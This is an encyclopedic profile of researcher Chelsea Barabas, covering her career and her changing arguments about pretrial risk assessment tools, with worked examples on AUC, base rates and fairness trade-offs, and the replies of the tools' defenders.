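# Chelsea Barabas: career and work on algorithms in criminal justice

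## Education, posts and collaborators

Chelsea Barabas is a researcher who studies how courts, police and schools in the United States use data to predict people's behavior and watch them. She studied sociology at Stanford and then took two graduate degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Much of her work concerns pretrial risk assessments, which are statistical tools that score an arrested person's chance of missing court or being arrested again before trial. Judges use the scores when deciding on release. In 2017 and 2018 she wanted researchers to use these tools to find the causes of crime instead of predicting it, but in 2019 she called on jurisdictions to reject their pretrial use. Since 2020 she has turned to studying the institutions that hold power over defendants, and has defended a researcher's right to refuse some kinds of data work.

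### From technology hiring to decentralised publishing

Barabas earned her Stanford degree in 2009, according to the title page of her master's thesis, *Engineering the American Dream* (2015). She wrote the thesis in MIT's Comparative Media Studies program while working at the Center for Civic Media, a group at the MIT Media Lab, which does research across technology, design and the social sciences. Ethan Zuckerman, who directed the center, advised her.

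The thesis is about why the American technology industry employs so few women and members of minorities. The usual explanation was a "pipeline problem", meaning that too few people in these groups had the schooling and support to acquire technical skills. Barabas instead studied the employers. She interviewed more than a dozen founders and leaders of technology companies about how they recruit, and found that they judged merit largely by a candidate's previous employers and university. Hiring on those signals kept the industry insular, regardless of how many qualified candidates the schools produced. The interviews are good evidence of what executives look for, but they can't be used to measure how many capable applicants are shut out as a result.

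She also examined two possible remedies. The first was CODE2040, a non-profit that was trying to raise both the supply of Black and Latino engineers and the demand for them, partly, according to Barabas's *Thesis Summary*, by building a brand around top minority talent. Barabas worked with the organisation on the research, so her chapter on it isn't an outside audit. The second was "algorithmic recruitment", which applies machine learning to large data sets to rate technical candidates. She saw it as a way to correct old biases in the labour market, though one limited by pitfalls. This was a fairly hopeful view of software that scores people, and some of that hope remains in her first writing on criminal justice.

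After her master's degree, Barabas became Head of Social Innovation at the Media Lab's Digital Currency Initiative. According to MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing's *Chelsea Barabas*, she studied the social and political implications of cryptocurrencies and decentralised infrastructure there. Her main work from this period was a long report, *Defending Internet Freedom through Decentralization* (2017), written with Zuckerman and Neha Narula, the initiative's director. The three asked whether software with no central owner could loosen the hold of a few large platforms on public speech. They considered whether it could let people publish and find material without an intermediary able to censor it, or help new platforms compete by letting users take their data and contacts with them.

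The authors did case studies of eight projects. Some were federated social networks, such as Mastodon and Diaspora, in which separately run servers exchange posts. Others provided components that a network could be built on, such as distributed storage (IPFS) and online identity (Blockstack). Steemit rewarded its members in its own digital currency.

They found promising software but doubted that it would solve the problem alone. Storage that censors can't reach keeps a post available, but few people will see the post if it never appears near the top of anyone's feed. Most people don't want to run their own server or manage cryptographic keys, so they will turn to a company that does it for them, and that company will face the same pressure to grow. People join social networks because their friends are already there, and advertising rewards whoever holds the most data. Their best evidence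 was that today's giant platforms grew on the Web's own open and distributed protocols. Bitcoin's supposedly scattered miners had also gathered into large pools.

In a passage that Nieman Lab (2017) highlighted, the authors traced much of Mastodon's growth to controversial communities that centralised platforms had removed, and thought this might put off other users in the long run. They recommended a competitive market of platforms with different rules for speech. To get there, they wanted users to have rights over their own data and funders to pay for security software that ordinary people could use. On this view, redesigning the protocol would do little while the business incentives stayed the same, and Barabas later reasoned in a similar way about courts.

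### The Initiative and its evaluation

Barabas moved into criminal justice through the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a philanthropic programme that the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society ran jointly from 2017 to 2022. She was a research scientist at the Initiative, in a Media Lab group listed in DSpace@MIT's *Barabas, Chelsea* as Humanizing AI in Law.

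The Initiative was large for its field, with $26 million from donors by 2017. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Luminate, a foundation that grew out of the Omidyar Group, each gave $10 million, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million. The Miami Foundation managed the money and in 2021 hired a consultancy, Caribou Digital, to assess what the spending had achieved. Its evaluators, Etulain, Barry and Horváth, reported in 2022 that about $23 million had gone to 39 grantees for 42 projects.

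The two host institutions received $14.5 million in five awards, or 62 percent of the money. Another 29 grants, worth $8.1 million, went to organisations that the hosts and the director, Tim Hwang, knew through their networks. Only the remaining seven grants, worth $750,000 together, came from an open call, which was about AI and the news. The organisers wanted to choose grantees quickly and with little formality, an approach the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset".

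The programme's grantees produced more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic papers, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Ten grantees linked a specific change in policy or company practice to their work. Seven others, who received 6 percent of the funds, reported nothing beyond their outputs. Etulain and colleagues also concluded that the programme's structure and incentives had not led to sustained collaboration between its two hosts.

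These findings rest mostly on the grantees' own accounts. The evaluators read more than 200 documents, largely proposals and reports that grantees had written for their funders, and interviewed 30 people, only two of whom came from outside the programme. Eight of the 37 organisations that received the survey answered it. Nobody had written down at the start how the grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators reconstructed that theory afterwards. They concede that people had mostly offered or inferred the examples of influence and had explicitly measured little of it. They also didn't compare the grantees with similar groups that went without a grant. The evaluation is therefore a good record of who received grants and what people claim the grants achieved, but it can't be used to work out how much would have happened without them.

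Researchers at the two hosts, including Barabas, urged Massachusetts legislators in a letter to study risk assessments before requiring them, and the legislature then changed its bill along those lines. The evaluators based their account of this success on the hosts' own grant reports and an interview with Joichi Ito, who had signed the letter. There is little doubt about the sequence of events, but it is less clear whether the letter caused the change.

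### The Berkman Klein connection and the co-authors

Barabas is not on record as a member of the Berkman Klein Center, but she held an MIT post in the Initiative, which the center co-ran, and wrote with people who worked at the center. The center published *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (2017), by Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues. It also has a page for the *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, by Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re* (2018) describes the follow-up as a letter on behalf of researchers at both institutions. The center also posted the 2019 statement against pretrial risk assessments.

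None of this amounts to an appointment at the Berkman Klein Center. The biography on Barabas's website mentions no post there, and neither do the profiles that her later employers and fellowship hosts have published. The center's *People* directory, which covers the current community, does not list her. The center lists its alumni separately, so she may have had a past affiliation that her biographies omit. The Harvard fellowship she does list was at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School.

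Four co-authors recur in her work on courts. Joichi Ito directed the Media Lab until he resigned in 2019. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, co-founded the Berkman Klein Center and was one of its directors. Both signed the 2017 letter, as did Karthik Dinakar, a computer scientist who was then a research scientist at the Media Lab. Colin Doyle, a staff attorney at Harvard Law School's Criminal Justice Policy Program, joined later and wrote with Barabas and Dinakar when they began arguing against pretrial tools in 2019. The group's arguments draw on its members' knowledge of both predictive modeling and the legal requirements judges must follow.

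### Doctorate and later posts

By July 2020 Barabas had left the research post. SOUR's podcast episode *Why data scientists need to "study up"* (2020) introduces her as a former research scientist at the Initiative, a doctoral candidate at MIT and a Technology Fellow at the Carr Center, a fellowship she held from 2020 to 2021. She stayed at the Media Lab for her doctorate. MIT Media Lab's *Chelsea Barabas* lists her as a research assistant in Space Enabled, aerospace engineer Danielle Wood's group. She completed her doctorate in Media Arts and Sciences in 2023 with a dissertation on carceral technology, which institutions use to police, monitor, confine or punish people.

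She then went to the University of Texas at Austin, where the School of Information lists her as a Bullard Postdoctoral Fellow. In Houston, she joined the Edgelands Institute, which studies how digital surveillance is changing life in cities. The institute lists her as Research Associate and Curator (*Chelsea Barabas*). She also helps lead the No Tech Criminalization in Education (NOTICE) Coalition, a national network that opposes the spread of surveillance in schools.

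It is uncertain whether she still holds all three positions in late 2026. The fullest account, the Social Science Research Council's *Chelsea Barabas*, lists them in the present tense, with slightly different titles: Bullard Research Fellow in Austin, Curator and Lead Researcher at Edgelands, and member of the NOTICE steering committee. But that profile is undated, as are the Austin and Edgelands profiles, so they show only that she took up the posts around or after the end of her doctorate.

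### How a pretrial risk assessment works

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or magistrate decides whether the accused person can go home until trial, and on what conditions. By law, they generally consider whether the person will flee or harm someone. According to the Center for Justice Innovation, risk assessments were meant to help judges make this decision.

To build a pretrial risk assessment, developers collect the records of people whom courts released in the past and note who missed a hearing or was arrested again. They look for facts that correlated with those outcomes and give each a weight. Most of these facts come from criminal history. The Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns* (2019) lists records of arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. For each new defendant, court staff look up the same facts and add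 up their weights.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the most widely used tools, uses nine facts about a person, including age, any other pending charge, past convictions and past failures to appear. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a heightened chance of a new violent arrest. The judge receives the result before ruling, often with a suggested level of supervision, and is free to depart from it. Some judges depart from it a good deal or ignore it. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, studied judicial resistance to a related instrument that predicts reoffending.

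The tools predict arrests, which depend both on what a person did and on where the police were looking. Someone who commits a crime without being caught is recorded as a success. The data also leave out the people whom judges kept in jail, since nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

Developers usually report a tool's accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting as half:

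AUC = P(score with outcome > score without) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose a court releases ten people and police later rearrest two of them. Pairing each of the two with each of the other eight gives 16 pairs. If the tool scored the rearrested person higher in 11 of the pairs and there were no ties, its AUC is 11/16, or about 69 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a perfect ranking would give 100 percent.

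AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an AUC of 69 percent does not mean that the tool is right about 69 percent of people. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, though the predictions would then mean something different. A judge cannot learn from the AUC how likely a particular defendant is to be arrested again. A single overall AUC also does not show whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group of defendants than on another.

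That last question became a public controversy in May 2016, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner. Etulain and colleagues name the article among the events that shaped AI ethics while the Initiative was taking form. The reporters obtained the scores that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment from Northpointe, had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges in the following two years. The county used the scores mainly for decisions on pretrial release.

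Both kinds of error in COMPAS's risk ratings disadvantaged Black defendants. Among defendants with no new charge, it had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who faced a new charge, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for everyone, because Black and white defendants with the same score went on to face new charges at about the same rate. Both sides had calculated correctly but used different measures, which diverge whenever the base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted event happens, differs between groups. In the Broward data, the base rate was about half for Black defendants and about two fifths for white defendants.

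A simplified example with a wider gap shows the mechanism. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B are later arrested. In each group, a tool flags 60 percent of the people who are later arrested, and 60 percent of its flags are correct. In group A, it flags 50 people, 30 correctly and 20 wrongly, and those 20 are 40 percent of the 50 people who are not arrested. In group B, it flags 20 people, 12 correctly and 8 wrongly, and those 8 are 10 percent of the 80 people who are not arrested.

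## Position of 2017–2018: use data to find causes, not to predict crime

### The open letter to the Massachusetts legislature

In their open letter of 9 November 2017, Barabas and colleagues warned Massachusetts lawmakers that no risk assessment can avoid conflicts between fairness and accuracy. Eleven researchers from Harvard and MIT signed the letter as individuals. Besides Barabas, Ito, Dinakar and Zittrain, the signers included the law professor Christopher Bavitz, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Ronald Rivest, and Madars Virza, a research scientist at the Media Lab.

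They were writing about Senate Bill 2185, a broad criminal justice reform that the Massachusetts senate had passed on 27 October. If the legislature provided the money, the bill would have required the state's pretrial services to create or choose a risk assessment. Its only sentence on bias required officials to test the tool in Massachusetts and eliminate unintended bias. An amendment made the tool's factors, data and test results public records.

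The signatories wrote that such tools "may have a place in the criminal justice system" and could sometimes, by some measures, improve on current practice. They did not ask lawmakers to reject the tools, but they wanted the state to study five areas, ideally before requiring any tool and at the latest before building or buying one.

The first area was bias, where the state would need to adopt criteria for fairness, fit its data to the local population, and decide how to treat facts that stand in for race or class, such as housing and employment status. On validation, the signatories wanted officials in each jurisdiction to keep comparing predictions with what defendants went on to do, and an independent group to oversee the checks. They also asked for training for everyone who uses the scores, since the cut-off for "high risk" is a policy choice rather than a mathematical one. Their fourth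 concern was that tools don't distinguish between different risks. A defendant who may miss court because of mental illness needs a different response from one who may commit a violent crime. Finally, they asked whether the state should develop a tool itself or buy one, citing towns that had locked themselves into contracts for unreliable voting machines.

The letter's signatories wanted the state to give judges a framework for interpreting scores and to keep updating it with research on which release conditions lower which risks, a proposal that anticipated Barabas's next paper.

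The Massachusetts House adopted its own text, *House No. 4043* (2017), within days of the letter. Negotiators from the two chambers then dropped the mandate. The law that the Legislature enacted in April 2018 mainly requires pretrial services to develop programmes that reduce unnecessary detention and to remind defendants of their court dates. It also created a commission to examine bail, including the possible use of risk assessment.

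There is little sign that the letter caused these changes. In *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package*, a post he rewrote after the law passed, Brownsberger (2017), one of the negotiators, says that senators dropped their entire new bail procedure after steady criticism from people whose support they had expected. They came to fear that the procedure would lead judges to attach more conditions to release. He does not cite the letter or the risk tool as a reason. The Massachusetts Bail Fund, which posts bail for people who can't afford it, had opposed the tool outright. The state's highest court had also ruled in August 2017 that judges must consider a defendant's finances when setting bail, and the final law largely wrote that ruling into statute.

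The Massachusetts special commission on bail declined to recommend risk assessments "at this time" in its *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019). It objected that the tools rely on arrest data, which may be biased, and that many vendors keep their methods secret. It also saw little room for improvement. Colin Doyle, who by then had joined Barabas in opposing pretrial tools, gave the commission 2016 figures showing that judges' decisions jailed about 9 percent of defendants before trial, and that 86 percent of those released made every court date. Massachusetts judges also may not consider dangerousness when setting the amount of bail, so they could not lawfully use a score for future crime for that purpose. According to WGBH's *State Commission Recommends Keeping Cash Bail in Massachusetts at Least for Now* (2020), the head of the Bail Fund welcomed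 the decision on risk tools but complained that the courts had not changed their culture.

### The fairness dispute

Three months after the letter, Barabas and four other signatories took a more ambitious position in *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018). They argued that the debate over COMPAS had focused too much on how to balance accuracy against fairness, when the more important issue was what risk assessments are for.

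The dispute they wanted to leave behind was the clash between ProPublica's measure of fairness and Northpointe's. Take two groups of 100 people again, with 50 rearrests in the first and 20 in the second, but this time fix the meaning of every score. In both groups, a "high" score means a 60 percent chance of rearrest and a "low" score means a 10 percent chance. Let *h* be the number of people who score high. In the first group, the expected rearrests must add up to 50:

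0.6*h* + 0.1(100 − *h*) = 50, so *h* = 80

In the second group they must add up to 20, which gives *h* = 20. The rest follows from those two numbers.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 80 | 20 |
| High scores, then rearrest | 48 | 12 |
| High scores, no rearrest | 32 | 8 |
| Low scores, then rearrest | 2 | 8 |
| Low scores, no rearrest | 18 | 72 |

In the first group, 50 people have no new arrest, and the tool wrongly scores 32 of them high, or 64 percent. In the second group, it wrongly scores 8 of 80 high, or 10 percent. The opposite error is more common in the second group, where 8 of the 20 people with a new arrest had a low score, compared with 2 of 50 in the first. The designer can't even out these errors by moving people between the high and low categories without changing what a score means in at least one group.

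Barabas and colleagues cite Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who showed that, in general, the conflict disappears only when the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. They don't dispute the mathematics, but they object that settling the trade-off would not address the underlying problem. In this example, a court would still expect 50 rearrests in one group and 20 in the other however it distributed the errors, and the scores would not help it lower either number.

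### Four generations of risk assessment

Barabas and colleagues reviewed the history of the tools to show that they could serve purposes other than prediction. Criminologists commonly divide this history into four generations. In the 1920s, trained professionals interviewed offenders using a standard set of items to identify suitable treatment. They had no statistical check on their judgments, and by the 1970s critics considered the method subjective and inaccurate. Many people in corrections had also come to believe that no treatment worked.

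The second generation introduced regression, a statistical method that weights a set of facts to best predict an outcome. Developers favoured age and criminal history because these looked objective and predicted well. But nobody can change their age or their past convictions, so a high score helped officials decide whom to lock up but not how to make that person less likely to offend.

From the 1980s, reformers added factors that a programme might change, such as unemployment and drug use, which they called "criminogenic needs". Many of these were weaker predictors than criminal history, but developers included them because they could guide treatment. Fourth-generation tools, introduced in the 1990s, also cover traits that may affect how someone responds to treatment, such as self-esteem or a psychological disorder.

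Barabas and colleagues observed that the aim of risk assessment had moved from prediction to treatment, but developers still used regression to choose which facts to include. They worried that enthusiasm for machine learning, and for pretrial tools such as the PSA, would pull the field back towards pure prediction. They were partly concerned that by detaining someone because of a high score, a court may help create the record that produces a higher score next time. Time in jail can weaken people's family ties and make them lose their jobs, which makes further crime more likely.

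### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

A developer who uses regression keeps a fact if it improves the prediction, whatever the reason. An earlier arrest predicts a later one, but that doesn't explain why either happened. Machine learning can search many more facts and more complicated combinations of them, but selects them on the same basis. Barabas and colleagues therefore saw it as an extension of regression that would make the problem worse. Making a model easier to interpret would show how it reached a score, but not which facts cause crime or how many hours of therapy would lower someone's risk.

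They also thought regression gives a distorted picture of what people need. Developers tested many tools mainly on white men and then treated the resulting factors as universal. Some analyses of one of these tools, the LSI-R, found that it missed well-documented routes into crime for women, including childhood sexual abuse. Regression also leaves out conditions that nearly all defendants share. If almost every defendant is poor, poverty can't help predict which of them police will arrest again, even if it is a major reason they are in court.

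The paper's clearest example concerns policing. Prins and Reich (2018), in *Can we avoid reductionism in risk reduction?*, used a causal diagram in which intensive policing has two separate effects:

resentment of police ← intensive policing → rearrest

In a hypothetical example, police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and rearrest 60 of the 100 people there who have a record. They patrol another lightly and rearrest 20 of 100. Of these people, 80 in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second resent the police. Within each neighbourhood, those who resent the police are no more likely to be rearrested than those who don't.

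Across both neighbourhoods, police rearrest 52 of the 100 resentful people (48 in the first and 4 in the second) but only 28 of the 100 others (12 and 16). A developer without data on patrols would find that resentment predicts rearrest well, and might recommend therapy for "antisocial" attitudes. Even if therapy removed all the resentment, police would still make 80 rearrests, but they would make only 40 if they patrolled the first neighbourhood as lightly as the second.

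This result depends on the diagram being right. If resentment also leads people into confrontations with officers, it causes some of the rearrests, and therapy might prevent them. The data could show the same 52 and 28 whether or not this happens. To find out, researchers would have to offer the therapy to some people and not others and compare their rearrests.

That is essentially what Barabas and colleagues proposed. Machine learning would pick out facts that go together with reoffending, and researchers would treat these as hypotheses about what to change. They would then test the hypotheses with causal inference. In the version the paper recommends, each person has two potential outcomes, one with an intervention and one without it. The average effect is

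average outcome if everyone received the intervention − average outcome if nobody did

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment. But if researchers assign people to treatment at random, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their results estimates the treatment's effect. Where a randomised trial is impossible, researchers can compare similar people who happened to receive different treatment, but this is less reliable because the groups may differ in ways nobody recorded.

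### Two studies of supervision

The paper cites one study of each kind and describes both inaccurately. The first is a randomised trial in Philadelphia. Barabas and colleagues write that it showed light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision by law enforcement, but the trial's researchers reported no such reduction.

Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010), in *Low-Intensity Community Supervision for Low-Risk Offenders*, assigned 1,559 people on probation or parole to either the standard schedule of office visits or a reduced one. The standard group averaged 4.5 visits a year and the reduced group 2.4. After one year, the groups did not differ significantly in how many people faced new arrests, how often, how soon or for how serious a crime. The researchers concluded that a department could use fewer officers to supervise low-risk people, with no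 evidence of more crime. The result is useful to overstretched departments and to the people who no longer have to report as often, but it doesn't show that lighter supervision prevents crime.

CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, an entry in a US Justice Department catalogue of programme evaluations, reports that about 18 percent of the low-intensity group never received low-intensity supervision. The researchers rightly kept these people in the analysis, because removing them would have undone the random assignment, but including them makes any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

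The trial also relied on the kind of prediction that Barabas and colleagues wanted to move away from. The researchers chose the participants with a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees. People qualified only if more than half of the votes predicted no serious offence. In a later follow-up, *The effects of low-intensity supervision for lower-risk probationers*, Barnes, Hyatt and Ahlman recommended combining light supervision with reliable risk forecasting. The forecast identified people who might safely be supervised less, and the experiment tested whether they could be. The project used prediction and causal inference for different purposes, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp choice between them.

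For the second kind of study, Barabas and colleagues cited *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Electronic Monitoring* (Bales, Mann and colleagues, 2010), which compared 5,034 medium- and high-risk offenders in Florida who wore electronic tags with 266,991 who did not. Because courts had not assigned the tags at random, the Florida researchers used 122 facts about each person to estimate the chance of receiving a tag, and gave more weight to untagged people who resembled the tagged ones.

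Bales and colleagues found that monitoring cut the risk of failure by about 31 percent. Without the weighting, the reduction would have appeared to be 44 percent, because part of the apparent benefit came from differences between people who were tagged and people who weren't. The weighting can correct only for differences the state recorded, and according to a critique they cite, the method works only under limited conditions.

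Barabas and colleagues described this as a study of released defendants, but the people in it were serving sentences or were under supervision after prison. They wrote that monitoring reduced new criminal activity, though the study's measure of "failure" also covered absconding and breaches of supervision rules. They also wrote that monitoring did this more than GPS tracking, but GPS is a form of electronic monitoring, and it did slightly better than the older radio tags. The paper was right that the effect was weaker for violent offenders, which CrimeSolutions' *Electronic Monitoring (Florida)* also reports.

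A lower failure rate also doesn't reflect some of the harm monitoring can do. *Electronic Monitoring Reduces Recidivism* (National Institute of Justice, 2011) reports that 22 percent of 105 offenders interviewed said they had lost a job because of monitoring. The researchers interviewed whoever was available and willing, so the figure may not hold for everyone who is monitored. But it matters for an argument that unemployment can lead people back into crime.

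These mistakes weaken the paper's evidence that causal research had already found better interventions, though they don't refute the case for doing such research. Neither study tested a pretrial programme.

### How far the argument holds

Some decisions do seem to depend on a prediction. Barabas and colleagues cite Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors, who valued risk assessments for predicting more accurately than judges do. On this view, a judge at a bail hearing has to decide that day whether the defendant is likely to return to court. Knowing why people miss court would help the state design better services, but the judge would still have to make that decision. Even a programme that works may have too few places, and then someone must predict who needs it most.

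Barabas and colleagues answered that a bail decision is already an intervention. They cited Arpit Gupta and colleagues, who found that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases later offending. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found that detention weakens a defendant's position in plea bargaining, and that a conviction then makes formal employment less likely. A judge who considers only the risk of release will miss the harm that detention does. The judge can also choose among conditions of release, and needs to know which work.

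This is a good argument that prediction isn't enough, but judges still need predictions. To compare release with detention, a judge has to estimate both what the defendant will do if released and what jail would change. Barabas and colleagues partly concede this when they write that tools should help judges decide "whom to release, and under what conditions".

Causal research also has practical and ethical limits in courts. The paper cites a large survey in which only 16 percent of evaluations of criminal justice interventions were randomised experiments. Corrections departments may not be able to afford trials, and lawyers have been slow to accept them. Some scholars object to placing vulnerable people in a control group that doesn't receive a service that might help them.

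In reply, Barabas and colleagues compared courts with medicine, where the stakes can be just as high but regulators still require clinical trials before approving a new drug. Ethics boards protect the patients in those trials, and they saw no reason why courts could not have similar safeguards. They cited the legal scholar James Greiner, who blames the shortage of such experiments in the courts on a lack of political will.

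The comparison with drug trials works better for services such as court reminders or therapy than for detention. Defendants in custody, unlike patients invited to join a drug trial, are in a poor position to refuse, and an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers jail people at random. For detention, Barabas and her co-authors recommended observational studies. Gupta's group and Dobbie's group both relied on courts often assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Because some judges are stricter than others, similar defendants end up with different outcomes, which researchers can compare without changing anyone's treatment.

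Measuring the outcome is a harder problem because arrests depend partly on policing. Researchers who test an intervention by counting rearrests therefore repeat the tools' flaw. Random assignment makes the people in the two groups alike, but it can't correct the count if the intervention changes how closely officials watch them. An electronic tag may discourage violations and also reveal ones that would have gone unnoticed, and the Florida figures combine both effects. Fewer patrols would lower arrests whether or not they affected crime.

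Barabas and colleagues had only a partial answer. They noted that an experiment produces new data, so researchers don't have to rely entirely on old records. They also wanted ethnographers to work with statisticians to observe how an intervention operates and how the research itself might distort the results. Neither step provides a measure of crime that is independent of policing. Missed court dates are easier to study because the court directly observes who fails to appear. The proposal is therefore stronger for programmes that help people return to court than for those meant to prevent crime.

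## Position of 2019: reject pretrial risk assessment

### The July statement

In 2017 Barabas asked Massachusetts to study risk assessments before requiring them, but by the summer of 2019 she was telling courts to turn to other reforms. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle wrote that pretrial tools have defects that better engineering can't remove. The statement was signed by 27 researchers, including Martha Minow, a director of the Berkman Klein Center. The center lists California, Los Angeles and Missouri as recipients of the statement. An earlier copy, with 18 names, went to an Illinois Supreme Court commission on 30 June.

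The authors first argued that what the tools measure doesn't match the risks of flight and serious harm that judges must weigh. Many tools give a single score for "pretrial failure", which lumps missed hearings together with new arrests. Tools with separate scores often define danger loosely. Colorado's tool counted any new criminal filing as a threat to public safety, even one for a traffic stop. As the signatories of the 2017 letter had warned, a judge can't tell from a score that mixes different risks whether someone needs a text reminder or an order to stay away from a victim.

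Some tools predict arrests for violence separately, but these arrests are very rare. In the data behind the PSA, 92 percent of the people the tool flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 98 percent of those it did not flag.

The authors thought a flag alone would hide this from judges. They cited an experiment in which participants greatly overestimated how often people labeled high-risk reoffend. They also cited research suggesting that a model can only narrow one person's risk of violence to a very wide range, such as 20 to 60 percent. They argued that the tools can't separate dangerous people from safe ones because nearly everyone's range overlaps with everyone else's.

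Their remaining objection was to the records. Fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter of reported property crimes lead to an arrest. Police also arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. According to one study they cited, Black Americans were 83 percent more likely than white Americans to be arrested for marijuana at age 22, and 235 percent more likely at 27, although the two groups used the drug at similar rates. They described comparable gaps in charges, convictions and sentences, all of which developers may use as data.

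The authors concluded that "these problems cannot be resolved with technical fixes." The 2017 letter, by contrast, had accepted that the tools might have a place in the courts and listed what a state should check first. Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Zittrain signed both documents.

On 17 July the three authors made the argument in a New York Times opinion piece. They repeated the 92 percent figure and called the tools "virtually useless" for identifying who would commit violence. They pointed out that Washington, D.C., releases 94 percent of the people it accuses of crimes, and that police arrest only 2 percent of those people for violence before trial. Many states jail 30 percent or more. They blamed the difference largely on judges' fear of having released someone who then did something terrible, and worried that software would make this fear look scientific.

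MIT Media Lab's *Expert testimony* (2019) applied similar objections to PATTERN, a tool that scores federal prisoners' risk of committing crimes in the three years after release. It predicted "distorted results" and called PATTERN "ill-suited as a diagnostic tool" for choosing programmes that lower risk. Reviewers for the U.S. Department of Justice later found PATTERN accurate across five racial and ethnic groups, but found that its general recidivism scores still overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The overprediction gives some support to the word "distorted", but not to the claim that such tools can't predict.

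### A rare event

An invented example shows how both sides can read the same numbers. Suppose courts release 1,000 people, and police arrest 20 of them for a violent crime before trial. A tool had flagged 10 of those 20 and 98 other people.

| | Arrest for violence | No arrest for violence | Total | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 10 | 98 | 108 | 9.3% |
| No flag | 10 | 882 | 892 | 1.1% |

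Barabas and her co-authors would look along the top row, where about 91 percent of the people with a flag have no arrest for violence. A judge who predicted that nobody would be violent would be wrong about 20 people. The tool is wrong about 108, with 98 false alarms and 10 misses. This is what they meant when they wrote that the tools sacrifice accuracy.

A defender of the tools would point out from the two rows that people with a flag are arrested for violence at about eight times the rate of everyone else, and would add that the tool's AUC is 70 percent. The gap is narrower but still fourfold in the PSA's own data, at 8 percent against 2 percent.

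The example also shows a weakness in the point about overlapping bands. With these numbers, ordinary 95 percent margins of error run from about 5 to 16 percent for people with a flag and from about 0.6 to 2 percent for the rest, so the two ranges don't overlap. Nobody can say which 10 of the 108 flagged people will be violent, but that doesn't make the two groups indistinguishable. The authors had better support for their claim that no tool can find people who are more likely than not to commit a violent crime.

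### The defenders' replies

Two days after the Times article, the legal news service Law360 published a reply, *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* (Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin, 2019). The reply argued that the tools estimate relative risk, which is why researchers judge them by how well they rank people. Sarah Desmarais is a psychologist who has developed such tools, Brandon Garrett is a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist.

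They also said the statement contained factual errors. It described most risk assessments as proprietary, but the PSA's scoring rules are public, and the three said the same of most widely used pretrial tools. The PSA also scores missed court dates separately from new crime. These corrections are fair for the PSA, but a missed date is still a poor measure of flight, since people also miss court because they are ill or have the wrong date.

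Their reply on race is less convincing. They said that most tools, including the PSA, use convictions rather than arrests. But the statement had objected to convictions too, and developers usually test scores against new arrests, whatever facts go into them. The three replied that this is a problem with how researchers study the tools, and that researchers could measure other outcomes. They added that judges already consider criminal history and also see the defendant's face.

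A fair amount of research supports the claim about ranking. In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (2021), Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six tools and typically found "good to excellent" validity. Where they could compare racial groups, the tools generally performed about equally well. In three comparisons, however, performance was notably lower for defendants of colour than for white defendants, though still fair to good. Eleven studies is little evidence for a technology that about two thirds of surveyed counties were using.

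The fullest defence came after the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted the tools, turned against them in 2020. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) argued that the tools should be compared with an unaided judge, because judges will assess risk with or without a tool, usually in a few minutes and from the same criminal records. Decades of research in many fields have found statistical predictions more accurate than unaided human ones. A formula's weights can also be inspected, and its biases are easier to correct than a judge's.

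The three wrote that studies of these tools are largely why anyone knows how seldom released people turn violent, typically less than 1 to 3 percent. Barabas and her co-authors had treated that figure as damning, but a defence lawyer can quote it when arguing for release. The three also agreed with the institute that the law should presume release and that courts should jail very few people before trial.

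### Whether a ranking can justify detention

The two sides therefore agree on much of the question of accuracy. Both accept that most people with a flag will not be violent, and the statement's own figures show that a flag has some predictive value. They disagree about whether a better ranking is a good enough reason to jail somebody, or to keep using a tool that might lead a judge to do so.

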